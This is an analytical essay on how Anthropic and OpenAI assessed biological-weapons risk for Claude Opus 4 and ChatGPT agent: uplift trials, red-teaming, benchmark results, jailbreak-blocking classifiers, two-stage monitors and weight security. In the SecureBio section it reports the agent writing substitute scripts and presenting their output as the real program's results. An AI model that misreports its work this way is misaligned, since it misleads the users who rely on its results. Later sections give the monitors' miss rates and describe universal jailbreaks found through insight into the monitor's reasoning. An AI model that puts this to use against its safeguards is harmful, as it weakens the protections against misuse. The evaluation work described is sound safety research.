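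Expert red-teaming, in which specialists question a model as a malicious user would, had no numerical threshold. Over three days, biosecurity specialists from Deloitte talked to ordinary and helpful-only versions of both new models and reported whether releasing them without ASL-3 safeguards would meaningfully increase the risk. They saw substantially greater risk from Opus 4 in certain parts of the process of acquiring a weapon. Both models still made critical errors that would have prevented success "for many actors", which leaves open the possibility that a few would have noticed and corrected them. Several outside testers also told Anthropic that Opus 4 performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested before. Their report is hard to weigh because Anthropic did not say what the difference was, but they did have other models to compare it with.

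The four tests differed in form but were not fully independent. Deloitte graded the planning trial, carried out the red-teaming, wrote the knowledge questions and helped develop the virology tasks. If its specialists were wrong about which steps are hardest for a beginner, the error could affect all four tests.

### Why Claude Sonnet 4 stayed at ASL-2

Anthropic justified leaving Sonnet 4 under the weaker protections mostly by comparing it with its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which it had already judged to be sufficiently far below the threshold. Sonnet 4 was only slightly better. Its uplift in the planning trial was 1.70, against 1.53 for the older model. Deloitte's red-teamers found it similar to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and clearly weaker than Opus 4. It did worse than its predecessor on the Virology Capabilities Test. Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4 "did not approach the ASL-3 thresholds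 of concern".

This overstates the case a little. Sonnet 4 scored above the rule-out line of 0.5 on both virology tasks, so by Anthropic's own rule it needed further evaluation. Anthropic correctly said that Sonnet 4 remained below the rule-in line of 0.8, but the relevant test for keeping a model at ASL-2 is whether it scores below the rule-out line. On the second task, Sonnet 4 scored 0.635, which was closer to Opus 4's 0.72 than to the rule-out line.

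The planning trial had a weakness here too, because the Sonnet 4 group used an early version of the model that Anthropic thought was probably less capable than the one it released. The company called the results initial and planned more testing, but did not expect it to change the decision. That expectation was reasonable, given the red-teamers' report and the fact that the uplift would have had to rise by almost two-thirds to reach 2.8. Still, Anthropic relied on a trial that may have understated the model's ability when it ruled out ASL-3 for Sonnet 4.

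Anthropic was more cautious in choosing which scores to report. It tested many versions of each model during training, including helpful-only ones, and found that different versions were strongest in different areas. Its internal report to the people making the decision combined the highest scores that any version had achieved. The released model might therefore have been weaker than the report suggested, which is safer than underestimating it.

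### Ruling out ASL-4

Anthropic's policy allowed it to release a model under ASL-3 only after showing that the model did not need the next level up. Opus 4 would have needed that level if it could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme, for example by designing new weapons. Anthropic relied on three pieces of evidence, none of which shows much by itself.

The first was a set of questions from SecureBio about unusual ways to engineer harmless organisms. Opus 4 averaged 0.45 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 0.41, a difference well within the margins of error Anthropic gave, so there was no sign of a large advance. However, SecureBio expected human experts to score only about 10%, so both models were probably already far above them. Anthropic acknowledged that when each model is compared only with the one before, many small steps can add up to crossing an important threshold unnoticed,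 and it declined to treat the result as strong evidence.

Anthropic and the company Faculty.ai also gave the models six computational tasks on analysing and engineering pathogens. Every model scored clearly below the rule-out line on four of them, but half of the new models' outputs scored above it on one of the other two. Anthropic discounted some high scores because the models had looked up published answers instead of solving the problem.

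Finally, one specialist in bioengineering and biosecurity spent two days questioning helpful-only versions of the models. The specialist found that Opus 4 gave some help in at least one place but was about as capable as Claude 3.7 Sonnet overall.

The conclusion that Opus 4 was below ASL-4 is still more secure than the evidence for it might suggest. To reach ASL-4, a model has to add something to the work of trained professionals, and Opus 4 was still making critical errors when it advised beginners. Anthropic therefore needed much less evidence to rule out ASL-4 than to rule out ASL-3, where the model had performed close to the threshold.

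### Epoch AI's assessment

On 13 June 2025, three weeks after the release, Epoch AI published a review of how eight AI developers test for biological risk, with the Opus 4 decision as its starting point. Epoch AI concluded that the existing tests did not provide strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons, but that Anthropic was still "largely justified" in applying ASL-3.

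The two are consistent because most of the tests could only rule danger out. Once models were passing nearly all the published tests, the results no longer gave reassurance, but they did not prove danger either. Epoch AI thought the danger plausible enough to justify precautions. It also noted that the tests hardly addressed hands-on skill and access to a laboratory, the two obstacles that sceptics consider most important.

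Epoch AI's main criticism was that outsiders could not check the results. Anthropic had not published the rubric for the planning trial, so it is impossible to know what a score of 25% or 63% means. Publishing a detailed list of the steps towards a weapon would be dangerous, but Anthropic could have given the range of possible scores without helping an attacker. Knowing whether a plan could score more than 100% would resolve the puzzle of the 125% line. Epoch AI added that Anthropic's process for getting from these results to its decision was also rather opaque.

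The review also raised the question of incentives. A developer that finds dangerous abilities in its own model must pay for safeguards and inconvenience some customers, so it has a reason to test lightly or report less than it finds. Kaplan told Perrigo earlier in May, "We really don't want to impact customers." Anthropic's decision went against that interest, which makes its declaration more credible than a claim of safety would have been, although the company could still sell the model with the protections in place. Tests by people with no stake in the result would be better evidence. Two government bodies, the US AI Safety Institute and the UK AI Security Institute, tested Opus 4 before its release, but Anthropic published none of their findings in the system card.

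Epoch AI's defence of the decision applies to more models than Opus 4, though the review did not spell this out, if a developer should take precautions whenever it cannot rule out the danger and the available tests can rule out very little. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already beaten expert virologists on SecureBio's test in February, and Anthropic had released it under ASL-2. Opus 4 was set apart by the rise in planning uplift from 1.53 to 2.53, the higher scores on the virology tasks and the opinions of the red-teamers. These differences are real but a matter of degree, so Anthropic had to decide how large an increase called for stricter precautions.

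The same problem applies to comparisons between companies. Epoch AI counted ten biological tests for Opus 4, most with a stated threshold, and four for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, with no specific thresholds. It considered o4-mini broadly as capable as Opus 4. OpenAI had released o4-mini five weeks before Opus 4 with a rating below High, and nobody knew how people using it would have scored in Anthropic's planning trial.

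## June and July 2025: the evidence behind the decision on ChatGPT agent

On 18 June 2025, almost four weeks after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, OpenAI announced that it expected its upcoming models to reach High capability in biology. It had predicted this in its system cards for deep research and o3, but this time it published a separate notice and briefed reporters. OpenAI thought it unacceptable to wait for a biological attack before deciding how strong its safeguards should be. It acknowledged that attackers still needed a laboratory and sensitive materials, but wrote that these barriers "are not absolute". It was putting safeguards in place while it invested in studies of how well novices do at harmless laboratory tasks.

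OpenAI still placed o3 below the High threshold. In Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent*, Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said he expected "some of the successors of our o3" to reach it, though the company gave no date. He also said OpenAI worried less about entirely new threats, which its framework reserves for the Critical threshold, than about people reproducing threats that experts already know well.

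The first such model came out 29 days later. OpenAI's forecast had come true quickly, but that is weak evidence that the models had changed, because OpenAI had also written the threshold, run the tests and made the decision.

### The statement of 17 July

ChatGPT agent combined several existing tools in one product: the multi-step web research of deep research, the browser control of Operator (an earlier OpenAI agent that clicks and types on web pages), a terminal for running code, and access to a user's files through services such as Google Drive. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) presented the product as an assistant that could use its own computer to handle complex tasks from start to finish. In the system card, OpenAI treated the launch as High but said it lacked definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm.

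Two OpenAI employees defended the decision in public posts. Boaz Barak, a member of the technical staff, addressed people who thought models only repeat what a search engine can find. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid*, quotes him as writing that this "may have been true in 2024 but is definitely not true today". Barak called the risk "very real", but added that OpenAI could not say for sure whether the model could enable a novice to cause severe harm.

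These statements are compatible because the first concerns information and the second concerns what someone could do with it. Barak argued that materials are less of an obstacle for biological weapons than for nuclear ones, so safety depends more on the scarcity of knowledge and laboratory skill. He thought that ChatGPT agent, without safeguards, could narrow the gap in knowledge, but he did not claim that it could supply the skill.

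Keren Gu, a safety researcher at OpenAI, described the threshold more loosely than the company's framework does. In a post that *GPT Agent Is Standing By* reproduces, she wrote that OpenAI classifies a model as High if it could significantly lower barriers to biological misuse before any safety controls, "even if risk isn't certain". The framework requires that the model give novices help that enables them to create a threat. By Gu's definition, ChatGPT agent may simply have qualified, and OpenAI would not have needed to call the decision precautionary. Gu did repeat the official caveat in the same series of posts. Nolan quoted the precautionary wording but also told readers that the rating meant the model could help novices create known threats, which OpenAI had said it could not establish.

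### An argument from small steps

OpenAI said that its previous models were already on the cusp of High capability and that ChatGPT agent was an incremental improvement on them. It reasoned that each recent gain might look minor in isolation, but several together could move a model across the threshold. The company therefore chose to apply the safeguards without waiting for a conclusive test.

This reasoning addresses the weakness that Anthropic had acknowledged in comparing each model only with the one before it. For example, the threshold might be 60 on some scale of ability, and tests might not reliably detect differences of less than 5 points. If four successive models were at 52, 55, 58 and 61, each would look about as capable as its predecessor, so a company that cleared the first would have grounds to clear all four, even though the last had crossed the threshold. Comparing the fourth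 model with the first would reveal the 9-point gain.

In practice, however, nobody knows where the threshold lies. If it could be anywhere between 50 and 65, the same four scores are consistent with the first model having crossed it and with the fourth still being below it. OpenAI's argument is likewise a good reason to stop and take precautions at some point, but not a reason to think that ChatGPT agent was the model that crossed the threshold. OpenAI wrote only that steps like these "can" carry a model over it.

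The argument would also have applied to o3 in April. OpenAI repeated in o3's system card that its models were on the cusp. It could have reasoned then that one more small step was enough, but it rated o3 below High.

A better comparison would use OpenAI's 2021 baseline and measure how much more a novice could do with ChatGPT agent than with the tools available that year, however small its lead over o3. None of the tests in the system card measured this. The only trial with novices used the product as OpenAI intended to release it, so it tested the safeguards and could not show how much the model would help a novice without them.

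OpenAI may have made the High classification in July partly because those safeguards were ready, though it did not give this as a reason. Under the framework, it could not have released o3 as a High model in April without showing that its protections were sufficient. By June it had installed early versions of the protections on o3 and other models and had used the experience to improve them. By July it could classify a model as High and still release it, which would have made a precautionary classification easier.

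### Results on the question sets

OpenAI gave ChatGPT agent four sets of written questions that it had also given o3 in April, so the two models are fairly easy to compare.

| Test | Human baseline | ChatGPT agent | Compared with o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions on five stages of creating a biological threat | None | Above 20% at every stage | o3 also above 20% at every stage |
| 350 virology troubleshooting questions | Average: 40% | Above the average | No higher |
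| 108 open-ended protocol questions | Median expert: 42%; consensus: 54% | Below the median expert | Higher |
| Tacit-knowledge and troubleshooting questions | 80th-percentile expert: 63%; consensus: 80% | Between the two baselines | o3 scored highest |

The protocol questions were the only set on which ChatGPT agent did better than every earlier model. OpenAI adapted them from the FutureHouse protocol questions that Anthropic had used for Claude Opus 4. In OpenAI's version, a model reads about the failed result of a flawed procedure and has to explain how to fix the procedure. There are no answer options, so it cannot score by guessing. Nineteen scientists with doctorates and more than a year of laboratory experience provided the baseline. Even with web access and its refusals removed, ChatGPT agent scored below their median.

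OpenAI's April figures make this result harder to interpret. OpenAI reported in April that a helpful-only version of o3 with browsing scored 43%, just above the median expert. In July it gave a lower figure for the same model, after further work to remove answers that the model might have found online. Going by the figures published at the time of each decision, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High although it did not beat the median expert, after placing o3 below High even though o3 did.

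The contradiction is smaller than it looks, partly because OpenAI did not present the expert median as a cutoff for High. The scores are also imprecise. On a set of 108 questions, one percentage point is about one question. A different sample of 108 similar questions could easily have changed a score by several points, and by as much as 9 on the usual 95% interval. OpenAI's published intervals don't include this uncertainty, because they reflect only how a model's answers vary when it attempts the same questions repeatedly. The results on the protocol questions support a modest improvement over o3 but are very little evidence of whether ChatGPT agent reached the High threshold.

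ChatGPT agent scored no higher than earlier models on the virology questions, which SecureBio supplied. All of the models beat the average human score of 40%, including GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in 2024. Since GPT-4o could already beat that average more than a year earlier, ChatGPT agent's doing so in July 2025 was not a sign of a new danger.

The 40% baseline comes from an easier format than the 22.1% that expert virologists averaged on the Virology Capabilities Test. In OpenAI's version, a person or model chose a single answer, while the 22.1% came from all-or-nothing marking. OpenAI adopted the stricter format in August on SecureBio's recommendation, according to the system card for its next major model, GPT-5.

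The tacit-knowledge questions were less open to contamination because OpenAI and the consultancy Gryphon Scientific had written them and never published them. Every model tested in July scored above 63%, a score that only about a fifth of the experts with doctorates would have exceeded. None reached the consensus baseline of 80%. Browsing improved scores somewhat, as it had in April, when it raised o3's result by 7%. In August, OpenAI reported that o3 was still the best model on this set, ahead of ChatGPT agent.

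Finally, the long-form questions had almost stopped being useful. OpenAI had already warned in April that models were close to the test's ceiling. The questions cover the process from choosing a biological agent to releasing it, and an older OpenAI model, o1-preview, graded the answers.

These results alone would hardly have justified a new classification, because ChatGPT agent improved on one set out of four and had no clear lead on the other three. The evidence for the incremental improvement OpenAI referred to must have come largely from the specialists who used the agent directly.

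### SecureBio's assessment

Eight members of SecureBio's AI group tested a helpful-only version of ChatGPT agent through the ordinary ChatGPT interface. They found it roughly as capable as o3 on tasks that needed little searching, and better on tasks that involved finding and analysing many sources. They thought this gave it some "qualitatively new capabilities" that would be particularly useful to a malicious user.

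SecureBio's clearest numerical result came from World-Class Biology, a set of very difficult questions written by experienced biologists to test expertise that few scientists have. The questions are harmless in themselves, and SecureBio uses them as a stand-in for more dangerous tasks. It picked ten that depended mainly on a thorough literature search and that o3 usually got wrong. ChatGPT agent answered 4 correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5 over ten runs. Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* lists this among the tests where the agent appeared to pose a greater risk than earlier models.

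Because there were only ten questions, a model no better than o3, with a 15% chance of getting each one right, would still have answered four or more correctly about 5% of the time. SecureBio had also selected the questions because o3 failed them, so a model that was no better overall but had different strengths would probably beat o3 on them. Across the full World-Class Biology set, o3 averaged 44%, almost three times its score on these ten questions.

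SecureBio also gave ChatGPT agent 15 questions from the Virology Capabilities Test, again chosen because o3 had failed them, and the agent failed them too. This suggests that the head start from choosing o3's failures does not fully explain the earlier gain, because it should have produced some improvement here as well. The ten biology questions rewarded searching, but many of the virology questions require practical judgement that is hard to look up.

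While SecureBio was running two of its private question sets, on human pathogens and on molecular biology, the product's behaviour appeared to change unexpectedly. It began to answer after a single step of about 15 seconds instead of a long series of searches, and its scores fell below o3's. SecureBio used only ten questions from each set, so the evidence is thin, but it also fits the idea that the agent's advantage came mostly from long searches.

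SecureBio also set three practical tasks on a computer:

- ChatGPT agent wrote code to design DNA fragments for a common laboratory technique and scored perfectly in nearly every run. OpenAI's August system card lists a perfect score for the helpful-only version of o3 as well, so this was no advance.
- In a simulated attempt to obtain a pathogen, it was partly successful and avoided a mistake that had tended to stop earlier models.
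- It could not install or run a program for designing proteins. It wrote its own substitute scripts and presented their output as the real program's results, as o3 had also done after similar failures.

The third result matters particularly for novices, because they would probably accept the numbers and base the next stage of the work on them, while a specialist might notice that they came from the wrong source.

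Two virologists from SecureBio, who had worked with dangerous human viruses for six and ten years, then questioned the agent for about ten hours. It gave more accurate references and links than earlier models, including to obscure publications. It could also handle background reading, experimental design, protocols and practical advice in a single exchange. The virologists thought this offered a clearer path to harm.

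### Seven experts and the helpful-only agent

OpenAI separately invited seven experts in biosafety and biosecurity to use a helpful-only version of the agent for three to five hours each. They tried potentially dangerous tasks, then filled in a survey about how well the agent performed, how much it might help different kinds of user, and how it compared with other models and resources. On a scale from 1 to 10, they rated its success at about 7.7 on average.

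The 77% rating is high, but it came from the people who used the agent and is not a measured success rate. OpenAI published no comparable figure for o3 or for a search engine. An expert can also easily work around a flawed answer by asking a better question or ignoring a bad suggestion, so the same session might have gone worse for a beginner.

The experts wrote that ChatGPT agent performed about as well as a subject-matter expert when retrieving or troubleshooting a protocol or answering a specialist question. It did worse when it had to operate software or carry out a series of actions, possibly because of incomplete responses and technical faults.

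The experts saw substantial potential uplift, particularly for graduate students and for researchers from other disciplines who already had laboratory experience and judgement. The agent might cut days of research to minutes for them. An undergraduate who knew some biology would still need practical skills and the judgement to assess the agent's answers. The agent also gave wrong details that could set back even semi-experienced users by months and cost them thousands of dollars.

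OpenAI's threshold for High concerns novices with a basic technical background, but the experts expected people with a stronger background to benefit most. Although OpenAI had identified help for experts as a separate danger and its safeguards covered it, such help does not count towards the threshold.

The experts thought the real threat would come from a resourceful novice who was willing to persist, which brings their findings closer to the threshold. An error that sets the work back three months may stop someone who gives up easily, but a patient person might recover from several such errors if the agent or someone else could help identify what had gone wrong. The sessions could not test this, because the seven experts spent 21 to 35 hours in total with ChatGPT agent, and OpenAI believed an attacker would need to use a model for weeks or months.

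The evidence that the model had not reached the higher, Critical threshold was more straightforward. Specialists from Signature Science, a company that works on national security in the life sciences, designed scenarios to test whether the model could help create new biological threats. They found that it summarised published research well but did not significantly help them design anything new, feasible and dangerous. None of their sessions received a Critical rating.

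### What browsing and tools added

Question sets could measure only part of what SecureBio's testers found new, because they give the model the problem to solve. Someone working on a long project must also decide which problems to solve and in what order, find the relevant publications and fit the results together. A model that can do some of this work is more useful than one that answers the same questions equally well but relies on the user to ask them.

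OpenAI's precautions against cheating may also have hidden some of the benefit of web access. A model that can browse the web can find the answer to a test question without working it out, and OpenAI treats the resulting score as contaminated. In August, OpenAI said that for the protocol questions it had blocked certain websites, used an automated classifier to flag suspicious browsing and reviewed every flagged case by hand. These checks make sense for a test of reasoning, but they exclude the kind of searching that Epoch AI had said a real attacker could do.

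Help with finding information counts as uplift only if the person could not have found it otherwise, and people already had search engines in 2021. Some of the World-Class Biology questions that SecureBio chose depend on a fact in a single publication, and others on facts scattered across several. The agent's score on these questions, together with the virologists' report about obscure sources, suggests that the agent could do more than save a competent searcher time. How much more is unclear, because SecureBio reported no scores for novices using a search engine on the same questions.

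Results from outside biology show a similar pattern. *GPT Agent Is Standing By* reports that ChatGPT agent scored 68.9% on BrowseComp, a test of finding information online, against 51.5% for deep research and 50% for o3. On a set of short factual questions, however, it was slightly less accurate than o3 with browsing (91.4% against 95.4%) and gave wrong answers more often (7.9% against 4.6%). OpenAI found that some of the lost marks came from flaws in its own answer key, which the agent's more thorough research had exposed. The agent therefore seems better at long searches, but little or no better at looking up simple facts.

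ChatGPT agent's ability to act, which set it apart from a chatbot, contributed less than its ability to search. It failed to run the protein-design program, and OpenAI's seven experts found it weaker at carrying out actions than at answering questions. *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) describes similar results from tests developed that year by SecureBio, where both authors are directors. Agents could use protein-design tools effectively but applied their knowledge inconsistently over several steps. In 2026, however, SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that a later OpenAI model excelled at such multi-step workflows.

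Even so, better tests of agents would not have shown OpenAI whether a novice could succeed. Mueller and Donoughe write that how benchmark scores translate into real-world risk "remains an open question". They made reducing this uncertainty a priority for SecureBio in 2026.

### Why ChatGPT agent and not o3

An obvious objection to OpenAI's decision is that ChatGPT agent performed much like o3 in most of its tests. If the evidence justified treating the agent as High in July, it is hard to see why o3 was not treated the same way in April. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argues more broadly that companies usually fail to explain why they interpret results as a sign of safety when the results often look strong. It also discusses OpenAI's statement that its models were on the cusp.

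SecureBio's figures for o3 support the objection. On its human pathogens test, o3 scored 58.3%, while human experts answering questions in their own fields scored 30.8%. On the molecular biology test, o3 scored 49.2% and the experts 32.4%. OpenAI did not publish these figures until August. A high score on written questions does not prove that a model can help a novice in a laboratory, but this reservation also applies to ChatGPT agent, so it cannot justify rating the two models differently.

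OpenAI could reply that ChatGPT agent was better at finding and combining scattered information, and that SecureBio considered this ability new. This is the best available reason for distinguishing the two models, but the difference is one of degree, since o3 could browse and OpenAI had been selling a research agent since February. On balance, the objection weakens the April rating more than the July one. OpenAI was probably right that it could not rule out the danger from ChatGPT agent, and the published results suggest that it could not confidently have ruled out the danger from o3 either.

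Nikki Teran is a consultant to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats. In *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, Teran praised OpenAI for using the High classification without definitive evidence, and called this kind of precaution essential for new technologies. *GPT Agent Is Standing By* similarly argues that a company should have safeguards in place when it might need them, rather than wait until it can prove that it does.

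The case rests on a point OpenAI had made about its GPT-4 experiment, that missing a danger may do far more harm than a false alarm. Even a small and uncertain probability of an attack can therefore justify safeguards, but this argument is not evidence that the probability is higher. The classification is still a reason to be somewhat more concerned about the model, because OpenAI had private evidence and an incentive to avoid extra restrictions, but it does not show that novices could succeed.

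The agreement between OpenAI and Anthropic is also weaker confirmation because their evidence overlapped. *GPT Agent Is Standing By* says that people might dismiss Anthropic's declaration as paranoia or marketing, but that OpenAI's could not plausibly be either. The second declaration does make those explanations less likely, but both companies relied partly on SecureBio's tests and on laboratory questions from FutureHouse, and neither had results from a large laboratory trial with novices. If those shared sources misjudge what a beginner finds difficult, both companies may have made the same mistake.

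Anthropic had evidence from a trial in which people drafted plans with and without a helpful-only model. OpenAI had more detailed accounts from specialists of what its agent was like to use, but published no comparable trial with the safeguards removed. Its evidence that ordinary users would do better with the model was therefore more indirect, and depended more on the specialists' predictions about people less experienced than themselves.

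## What protections the two declarations put in place

Most tests of Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent measured the models without their safeguards, but the public could use the models only with safeguards in place. Both declarations were about what the models could do when nothing restricted them. The protections that followed could reduce only what users could obtain from the released products, and only as long as nobody stole the weights.

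### Anthropic's classifiers

People could use jailbreaks, prompts that make a model ignore its restrictions, to get around the refusal training that ASL-2 required. The most worrying are universal jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a field. When Anthropic wrote the ASL-3 standard, almost anyone could find and use one, according to its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025).

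For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic added classifiers, which are separate language models that check users' messages and Claude's replies in real time and block a narrow range of dangerous material. To train them, Anthropic described which uses it prohibited, which were clearly harmless and which fell in between, then generated artificial examples of each. The ASL-3 threshold covers four kinds of weapons, but at first the classifiers blocked only material on biological weapons.

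Slower and more powerful classifiers scan past conversations for jailbreaks, and contractors watch public forums and black markets for them. Anthropic also pays researchers between $1,500 and $26,000 for reporting a universal jailbreak. It can then generate variations on the attack and retrain the classifiers. In a trial of this method on old attack data, Anthropic cut the success rate of later attacks from 11% to 0.53%. The retrained classifiers also blocked 21.5% of harmless graduate-level biology questions, up from 17.9%. Organisations with a legitimate need can apply for an exemption, which Anthropic grants after vetting them.

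The best evidence that the classifiers made jailbreaking harder came from a public challenge on an earlier version, which guarded against questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past it on the first of eight questions, only four got past it on all eight, and they needed about 50 hours on average. Anthropic used smaller classifiers on Claude Opus 4 and set them to raise fewer false alarms, so it warned that they might be easier to beat. They blocked 98.3% of a collection of attacks that had worked in earlier testing, while an older system that had withstood thousands of hours of attempts blocked 93.1%. However, attackers can adapt, so these results cannot show how well the classifiers will block new attacks.

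Anthropic also reported that the classifiers blocked 72.3% of the questions in the Virology Capabilities Test, and gave this as evidence that they covered a broad range of harmful questions. But the test covers practical knowledge that legitimate researchers also need, so the figure suggests that the classifiers would often block virologists asking about ordinary lab problems.

### What ASL-3 left out

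Anthropic interpreted the policy's requirement to protect against persistent misuse as meaning that it had to put significant obstacles in the most likely paths to harm, and acknowledged that others might read it more strictly. It assumed that a novice would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so it did not design the protections to stop someone from getting a single commonly available fact or to block a jailbreak that works on only a few questions. It also excluded dangers unrelated to CBRN weapons.

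Anthropic expected a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak to be available on at most one day in every five to ten, or up to 36 to 73 days a year. Someone who needed steady help for months would keep losing access, but someone who could get a usable plan in one long session would only have to wait for a day when a jailbreak was available. Anthropic acknowledged that its protection was weaker in the second case, but considered that case less likely. The planning trials give some reason to take it seriously, because people with an unrestricted model wrote much better, though still flawed, plans within two days.

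### OpenAI's two-stage monitor

OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent to refuse all requests for help with biological weapons and to give only general answers about "dual-use" biology, meaning work that could be used for medicine or for an attack. It also added two automated checks on all of the agent's traffic, including users' messages, the agent's calls to outside tools and its final answers. A fast classifier flags content that concerns biology. A reasoning model then compares the flagged content with OpenAI's list of biological threats and determines whether the user may see it.

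OpenAI published two scores for each stage, recall and precision. Recall is the share of relevant content that a filter catches, and precision is the share of flagged content that is relevant. The last two columns convert these scores into counts.

| Stage | Recall | Precision | Missed, per 1,000 relevant items | Wrongly flagged, per 1,000 relevant items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | 0.960 | 0.737 | 40 | About 340 |
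| Reasoning monitor, on hard cases | 0.838 | 0.647 | 162 | About 460 |

OpenAI set the topic classifier to find at least 95% of biology-related material, because the reasoning monitor never checks content that the classifier misses. OpenAI accepted more false alarms from the classifier as a result, which do little harm because they only send harmless content to the reasoning monitor. False alarms from the reasoning monitor affect users directly, and about 35% of what it flagged in the test was safe to show.

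The two rows come from tests on very different material. OpenAI tested the topic classifier on content that resembled normal traffic. It tested the reasoning monitor on jailbreaks that had fooled an earlier version and on borderline cases that biologists had labelled by hand. If both recall figures applied to the same content and the errors were independent, the two stages together would miss about 20% of dangerous items. The miss rate for ordinary requests is probably much lower, but a determined attacker would try to produce the kind of hard cases used in the second test.

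The precision figure may not hold for normal traffic either, because dangerous requests are rare. If one biology conversation in 1,000 were dangerous and the monitor wrongly flagged 1% of the others, it would flag about 12 harmless conversations for every dangerous one it caught.

The model's training was another safeguard. On difficult prompts from testers with doctorates relevant to biosafety, ChatGPT agent gave a safe response 87.9% of the time without help from the monitor, compared with 77.9% for o4-mini.

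OpenAI bans users who try to create a biological threat and may report extreme cases to the police. The bans make repeated attempts risky. If someone asks 30 dangerous questions and the monitor misses each with a probability of 16%, independently of the others, about five answers will get through, but the monitor will almost certainly catch at least one of the other questions. When OpenAI sent two days of testers' traffic through its enforcement process, its staff identified and banned every active tester. A universal jailbreak undermines this defence because the monitor's errors are no longer independent, and a method that gets past the monitor once may do so every time. Both companies therefore concentrated on universal jailbreaks.

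Over four rounds of testing, the UK AI Security Institute found seven universal attacks that worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent, using inside information such as the monitor's reasoning. OpenAI patched all seven. FAR.AI, a research organisation that tests AI systems, spent 40 hours on the agent and found three partial weaknesses. It concluded that the agent resisted biological jailbreaks better than comparable models, but warned that the safeguards relied heavily on monitoring the agent's reasoning and tool use, which could become a single point of failure.

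OpenAI claimed that with these safeguards "users cannot cause severe harm" by the routes it had studied. That claim is stronger than its evidence supports. Later in the same system card, OpenAI accepted that someone might find a new universal jailbreak after release, and argued only that this would be difficult and that OpenAI could respond quickly.

In July 2025, OpenAI was still building a trusted access programme to give legitimate researchers broader access. Vetted customers in areas such as biodefence would receive detailed answers on dual-use biology, but OpenAI would continue to block help with weapons.

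### What novices got from the protected models

Anthropic and OpenAI each ran a trial that measured accessible capability, and Anthropic's also allowed a direct comparison with capability without safeguards. Anthropic recruited 24 people with science or engineering backgrounds but no biology experience, and asked them to plan how to acquire a dangerous virus. One group of eight had only the internet. A second also had a model with no safeguards. The third had a model with safeguards and a tool that applied an expert-written jailbreak.

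The group with the unrestricted model did significantly better than both of the others. Anthropic found no significant difference between the jailbreak group and the internet-only group, even though the jailbreak group had an extra day because of technical problems. So the model could help novices considerably, but users who jailbroke it seem to have got much less help.

With eight people per group, "no significant difference" is weak evidence of no benefit. A trial of that size can reliably detect only differences of about one and a half standard deviations or more. If scores varied as much as they seem to have in the main Opus 4 planning trial, the smallest such difference would be around 20 percentage points, so the jailbreak group could have gained 10 points without Anthropic noticing. Anthropic also warned against assuming that every jailbreak would degrade a model's answers as much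 as this one did.

OpenAI gave novices two one-hour quizzes about producing known biological threats. Each person took one quiz with search engines but no language model, and the other with a pre-release version of ChatGPT agent that had its safeguards in place. On one quiz, the average score was 50.5% with the agent and 44.7% without it. On the other, the average was 36.9% with the agent and 37.8% without it.

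OpenAI had designed the study to detect a gain of at least 0.6 standard deviations. The measured effect was well below that on both subjects, which is evidence against a benefit that large but does not rule out a smaller one. On the first subject, the published margins imply a 95% interval from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 15.

No group used an unrestricted model, so the small differences could mean that the safeguards blocked useful help, or that the agent offered little more than a search engine on these questions. OpenAI also cited the quizzes as evidence that users could not piece together dangerous information over several sessions. An hour-long quiz is a poor test of that, especially since OpenAI expected a real attempt to take weeks or months.

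### Protecting the weights

Anthropic added more than 100 security controls with ASL-3. An employee who needs access to the weights must now use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. Anthropic also began to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, which makes theft slow because the files are very large. At one megabyte per second, for example, copying a one-terabyte model would take more than 11 days, giving the security team time to notice. Anthropic described these limits as preliminary and did not publish the actual figures. It reported that 5.2% of its employees worked in security or related roles, near the bottom of the 5–10% range it expected in its policy.

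Anthropic did not design these controls to stop either state programmes that specifically target the company or about ten other groups with the resources of a state.

In a short passage of the system card, OpenAI listed security measures: access control, hardened infrastructure, monitoring and limits on outgoing data. It gave no figures or test results and did not specify which attackers these measures should stop. Critics objected that nobody outside the company could tell whether OpenAI had met the security requirement that came with a High classification.

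OpenAI said it kept its public account short because a longer internal report contained details that might help attackers. That is a good reason to withhold technical details, but naming the types of attacker, as Anthropic had done, would hardly help a thief. Still, Anthropic's longer account was also largely a self-assessment. Anthropic said that outside auditors had reviewed an early design of the controls and suggested important improvements, but it did not publish their findings.

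### Changes to Anthropic's commitments

On 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. The previous version explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new one excluded all insiders working for a state and all "sophisticated insiders", which Anthropic defined as people who have continuing access, or can request temporary access, to systems that process the weights. Because this definition depends on access rather than skill, it could include many ordinary engineers, though Anthropic did not say how many.

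Anthropic called this a "minor revision". It reasoned that the danger at the CBRN-3 threshold comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, so the standard did not need to cover these insiders. But an employee who leaked the weights publicly could give large numbers of people an unguarded model. Anthropic had considered whether a thief might make an unguarded copy widely available, and thought it unlikely. The two-person rule also gives some protection against a dishonest employee. The timing led critics to suspect that Anthropic had lowered a standard it could not meet, though no public evidence settles whether they were right.

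Another dispute concerned a promise from 2023. The journalist Garrison Lovely argued in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (Lovely, 2025) that Anthropic had released an ASL-3 model without keeping the commitment in the first version of its policy "to define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. The company later added that its current policy did define the capability thresholds for ASL-4. Lovely answered that the original promise had also covered specific warning tests.

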